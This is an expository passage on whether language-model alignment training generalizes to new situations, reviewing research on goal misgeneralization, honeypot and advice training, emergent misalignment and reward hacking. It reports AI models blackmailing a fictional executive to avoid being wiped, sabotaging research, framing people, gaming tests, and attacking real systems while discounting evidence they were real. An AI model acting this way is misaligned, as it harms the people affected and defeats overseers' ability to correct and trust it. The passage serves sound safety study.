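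Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get some critical attempt right the first time, but he thinks they can learn from failures before it. They should be able to learn a lot from weaker systems and small-scale models of the problem. He worries more that they won't use this opportunity, because companies can probably build valuable products without solving the problem, and nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late.

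### When more feedback would not help

Dense, direct training would not help if the goal and the proxy earned the same feedback throughout training and the feedback then stopped. Suppose every decision an ancestral human made had changed their brain according to its effect on fitness, until this mechanism switched off in 1800. Their descendants would have entered the industrial world with habits that had always served fitness, including the pursuit of wealth and standing, and nothing would have corrected those habits when wealth and standing stopped leading to larger families.

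The claim is too strong if the mechanism kept operating. A couple who spent their money on better schooling instead of raising another child would have become less inclined to make that choice again, and fertility might have recovered within a lifetime. The correction would have been quick because the feedback was dense. Because the feedback was also direct, it would have changed the couple themselves, without waiting for their genes to become rarer.

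The claim is also too strong for AI systems whose training includes even a few cases where the goal and its proxy diverge. Dense feedback lets the model learn more from each case, and a developer who finds one can add thousands like it. A model that already has the right concept may need fewer still. But none of this helps a developer who releases a fixed model after training it only on cases where goal and proxy agreed, even if training scored every step.

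## Does the alignment training of language models hold in situations it did not cover?

Language models are the most capable systems trained directly, and people constantly use them in situations their training did not cover. In *pretraining*, developers train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In *alignment training*, they then adjust the same parameters to make the model helpful, honest and harmless.

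A model may also act badly in a new situation because its reward was wrong or because it lacked the skill to do better, and neither is goal misgeneralization.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave models from several developers fictional jobs that led to an ethical dilemma. In one scenario, an AI whose stated goal is to serve American interests reads a company's emails. It learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. It can send emails, so it can threaten to expose him. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), models from all the leading developers resorted to blackmail, in up to 96 percent of cases.

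Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for Claude 4's behaviour in the blackmail test: its alignment training might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, its training in other skills might have had a bad side effect, or its alignment training might not have covered situations like the test. They think this lack of coverage was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of conversations with a user in which the model had no tools, whereas in the test it acted on its own and used tools such as email.

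They suggest that when a model meets such a gap, it falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acting as an AI in that story would be expected to. The second number in the toy program, *v*, likewise kept its starting value. A language model's starting point is its pretraining, which includes a great deal of science fiction about machines that turn on people.

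In a small experiment that fits this account, the team changed only the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often as "Claude", but much more often under other names. If the model always played Claude in alignment training, "Claude behaves well" and "an AI in this position behaves well" would have earned the same feedback, just as "get the coin" and "run right" did.

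The evidence against the other two explanations is less complete. Kutasov and colleagues point out that better alignment data reduced the bad behaviour, but better data could also have cancelled a habit that a faulty reward had created. They also found that further reinforcement learning made the models behave better, which counts against the idea that the alignment rewards encouraged blackmail. But this reinforcement learning used only tasks about avoiding harm, so it could not reveal a side effect of training in coding or other skills. A gap in coverage is the most likely cause, and lack of skill is the least likely, since the same model declined to blackmail Kyle after a little more training.

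### Practising for the test

To cover the missing situation, the team generated thousands of honeypots like those in the test, each offering an AI an unethical way to reach its goal, and kept only the transcripts in which the AI declined. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of these transcripts. The share of tests in which the model behaved badly fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

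They then had the model write new transcripts with an added instruction, such as "be honest" or "work within established rules", and removed that instruction before training. The model had declined in the old transcripts too, but in the new ones it more often discussed the ethics of its choice. The table gives the average result for tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes.

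| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Declining similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
| Declining, with better reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most relevant to distribution shift. In those conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI gave careful advice. The AI only talked and faced no dilemma of its own, yet training on these conversations worked as well on the tests as 28 times as much training on honeypots.

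Training on advice also carried over further than practice with honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues ran a broader automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score of those they compared. Practice with honeypots did not improve the results of such audits. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial honeypots, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

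A developer who trains a model on cases like those in a test can get an excellent score without making the model much safer elsewhere, and the test is then no longer a useful warning. For that reason, Kutasov and colleagues say they no longer train released models on these honeypots.

The explanation may be that one kind of example rules out more than the other. A transcript in which an AI ignores a chance to blackmail someone is consistent with a general respect for people, but also with a narrow habit of ignoring suspicious emails. A transcript that explains why blackmail would be wrong is harder to reconcile with the narrow habit. It gives more detailed feedback because it covers the AI's reasoning as well as its behavior.

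The quality of the reasons mattered a lot. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should act, and rewrote the answer to fit. When the team left out this step, the model misbehaved in 19 percent of tests instead of about 1 percent, so advice on the right subject was not enough. The improvement went beyond how the model talked about ethics, because the tests measured what it did.

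### Documents, stories and other broad training

Kutasov and colleagues also tried changing what the model falls back on. They took a base model, which had only been through pretraining, and trained it on artificial documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other tests. After general chat training, the rate of blackmail was 19 percent, compared with 65 percent without the documents and stories. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

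In a third, even simpler method, the team added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary chat exercises about harmful requests. The tools were useless for the task, and the user's request stayed the same. Performance on the honeypots still improved slightly but significantly faster than with the original exercises.

The documents did not fully remove the gap between Claude and the character it plays. Models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when the researchers asked "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?". The researchers also say they don't know exactly what makes a story helpful.

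OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* addresses a related worry that models trained on text about misaligned AI will learn to behave like it. *Midtraining* is an extra stage between pretraining and the later training that shapes behaviour. Researchers who discussed the results online reported that midtraining on documents about AI behaviour improved conduct in chat and in some tests of models acting as agents, where the documents had clearly targeted the behaviour being tested. They reported that it did not broadly improve results on the tests of scheming.

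Oddly, documents about misaligned AI helped as much as documents about well-behaved AI in most settings. The researchers suggested that both kinds made the relevant concepts more prominent, so later training could use those concepts more easily. If so, Anthropic's admirable fictional AIs may have helped partly by giving the model clearer ideas about AI conduct, not just by setting a good example.

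Other work is more encouraging. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic situations. Their models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training domains, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is direct evidence that training can carry over to subjects it did not cover. However, a new subject may be a smaller change than a move from answering questions to working unsupervised.

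Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten failures already had public tests, so the results are weaker evidence about failures that nobody has described.

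Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, gave a less hopeful assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training frequently generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in limited contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov's team show that some training methods change behaviour in situations well beyond their training examples, while Lindsey describes how such efforts often turn out across the company's work. A method that succeeds on three fictional dilemmas and a broad audit can still fail in many situations those tests did not cover.

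### Repaired in chat, unrepaired at work

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score by a trick, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) describes a model that learned such tricks in reinforcement learning and became misaligned more broadly. The original cause was a faulty reward that gave credit for cheating, and no change of environment is needed to explain that.

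The attempted repair is more informative. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* reports that the researchers gave the misaligned model standard training from human feedback. The model then behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. The faulty reward had caused the bad behaviour, but the repair was incomplete because the training did not cover work as an agent.

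Agentic work differs from chat in more than the subject of the request. An agent runs inside a *scaffold*, software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions to pursue a goal over many steps. It receives long streams of data, where a chatbot might get a short question. It combines simple actions, each of which can look harmless, into complicated ones. Its earlier actions change the situations it faces later, and its scaffold may prompt it to plan or to divide a task into parts.

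*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* cites experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, even without prompts designed to trick them. Kumar and colleagues found much the same with agents that use a web browser. Lack of skill is a poor explanation, because refusing is easier than completing the task and the models usually refused such requests in chat.

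Skill matters more in long tasks. Models become less reliable as an interaction continues, partly because mistakes in their earlier answers make further mistakes more likely. If an agent deletes the wrong file at its hundredth step because it has lost track of which folder it is in, the mistake is weak evidence about its goals.

Developers can also train models inside scaffolds, which should help. But other companies build most of the scaffolds in which a model will eventually run, and many don't exist when training ends. Realistic agentic training also costs more, and a long series of actions is harder for people to judge than a single reply. According to the paper, the evidence so far is preliminary, and the usual size of the gap between chat and agentic behaviour is unclear.

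It also describes *deliberative alignment*, in which developers train a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. Models trained this way are better at resisting attempts to trick them and take substantially fewer covert actions. As with Claude's advice on dilemmas, the training covers the reasons for an action as well as the action.

### Training that spreads too far

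Training on a narrow task sometimes changes a model's behavior more broadly than intended. Betley and colleagues found by accident that a model trained to write insecure computer code could become broadly misaligned, even in answers that had nothing to do with code. Other researchers have produced this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

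These models received bad lessons in the first place, so they are not examples of correct feedback followed by a shift. They can still show how far the effects of direct training reach. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured this with 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, all of which a model could answer in a harmful way. For each prompt *x*, they calculated

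*d*(*x*) = 1 − cos(*h*(*x*), *c*)

Here *h*(*x*) is a list of numbers describing the original model's internal activity when it reads the prompt, and *c* is the average of such lists for the harmful training prompts. The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The researchers recorded these distances before the harmful training, then trained the model and had another language model rate how evil its answers were, from 0 to 100.

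The closer a prompt was to the harmful training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a more distant prompt always got a less evil answer. Without the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07.

The pattern is noisier for individual prompts than those figures suggest. The researchers averaged the ratings in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer of each network that gave the best correlation, although many other layers showed the same trend. The judging model's ratings were imperfect, with a correlation of 0.60 with a human's. For all the training sets except insecure code, prompts close to the data also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more freedom to say something evil.

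Changing the format also had a large effect. Li's team rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The rate of misalignment was on average 52.5 percent lower with code than with advice. The test questions resembled requests for advice, so this result also fits the idea that training has the most influence in similar situations.

The experiments count against one popular explanation, that bad training switches a model to an evil character. When the researchers instead used a prompt to make a model play such a character, distance from the training data made no difference. They also looked for a shared "misalignment direction" in the networks' internal activity. In one model family, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (cosine 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost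 unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

If good lessons fade with distance in the same way, alignment training would have the least influence in situations least like its examples. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues studied only harmful lessons, but it fits a model that behaves well in chat and badly as an agent. The lesson in Claude's advice data did carry over from conversations about users' dilemmas to an agent's chance to blackmail Kyle, despite the different format, perhaps because the model represents the ethical problem similarly in both. Measuring the distance between those representations could test this.

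### Millions of ordinary conversations

All these experiments use situations that researchers picked to expose problems. Barnett and colleagues, who also think gradient descent is too direct to resemble evolution, argue that if alignment training broke down whenever conditions changed, we should have seen it in everyday use by now. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in training, often with new tools, and these systems are rarely, if ever, caught plotting against humanity.

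This is good evidence against the crude worry that models behave well only on exact copies of their training examples. Such models would be useless, and today's models are extremely useful. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are "pretty well aligned", although he remains very worried about future ones.

But a new input doesn't always reveal whether a model has learned the intended goal or a proxy. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to convert a family recipe from cups to grams. That exact recipe was probably not in the training data, but a model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is only to please will give the same answer. The CoinRun agent also completed many new levels while the coin remained at the right-hand end.

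A calculation shows how much this matters. If a model fails in a share *p* of distinguishing cases, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* independent cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For large *n*, this falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Ten million conversations without a failure would therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above about 3 in 10 million, provided every conversation could have revealed one. If only one in 100,000 could, there are 100 relevant cases, and the same record rules out only failure rates above about 3 percent in those cases. Both bounds hold only if somebody would notice every failure.

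How many conversations are relevant depends on the proxy. In everyday use, helping people and pleasing them often call for different answers, for instance when someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and models have often flattered users in such cases. Barnett and colleagues accept that flattery and reward hacking are real problems and among the most plausible future risks. But both can result from rewarding the wrong thing, such as a user's approval or a passed test, so they don't by themselves show that good training fails in new situations.

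Ordinary conversations offer far fewer chances to distinguish a model that accepts correction from one that accepts it only while it has no alternative. Barnett and colleagues compare this kind of suspicion to thinking that a coworker's homemade cookies might be poisoned, which would be absurd without specific evidence. They are right that a merely possible bad motive deserves little weight, but we also trust the coworker because we have long experience of how people behave when they could get away with harming others. We have much less experience of AI systems with that kind of opportunity, and some of it is bad.

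They also argue that the bad behaviour in such experiments is humanlike, which counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of alien drives. Kutasov's explanation of the blackmail supports this argument, because a model that falls back on stories written by people is copying something human. That makes its behaviour easier to understand, but it would be no less harmful to Kyle.

Part of language models' everyday record also comes from fixes made after release. Barnett and colleagues say that language models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and fixed them in later versions. This history is a good reason to expect further improvement where developers can see the failures and survive them, but it is weaker evidence that any one model's training would have held up without those fixes.

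By late 2026 there were also failures outside fictional companies. Lindsey lists cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the targets were real and carried on.

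The shift from simulated to real targets clearly played a part. If every target in training was simulated, the rules "attack practice targets" and "attack whatever the task requires" would have earned the same rewards. Training may also have over-rewarded finishing a task despite warning signs, which would be a faulty reward, and the model may have judged poorly what was real. Investigators often need to know what a model was thinking to separate such causes. Lindsey reports that a model's thinking is becoming harder to read from its written reasoning, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than its predecessors without writing out the steps.
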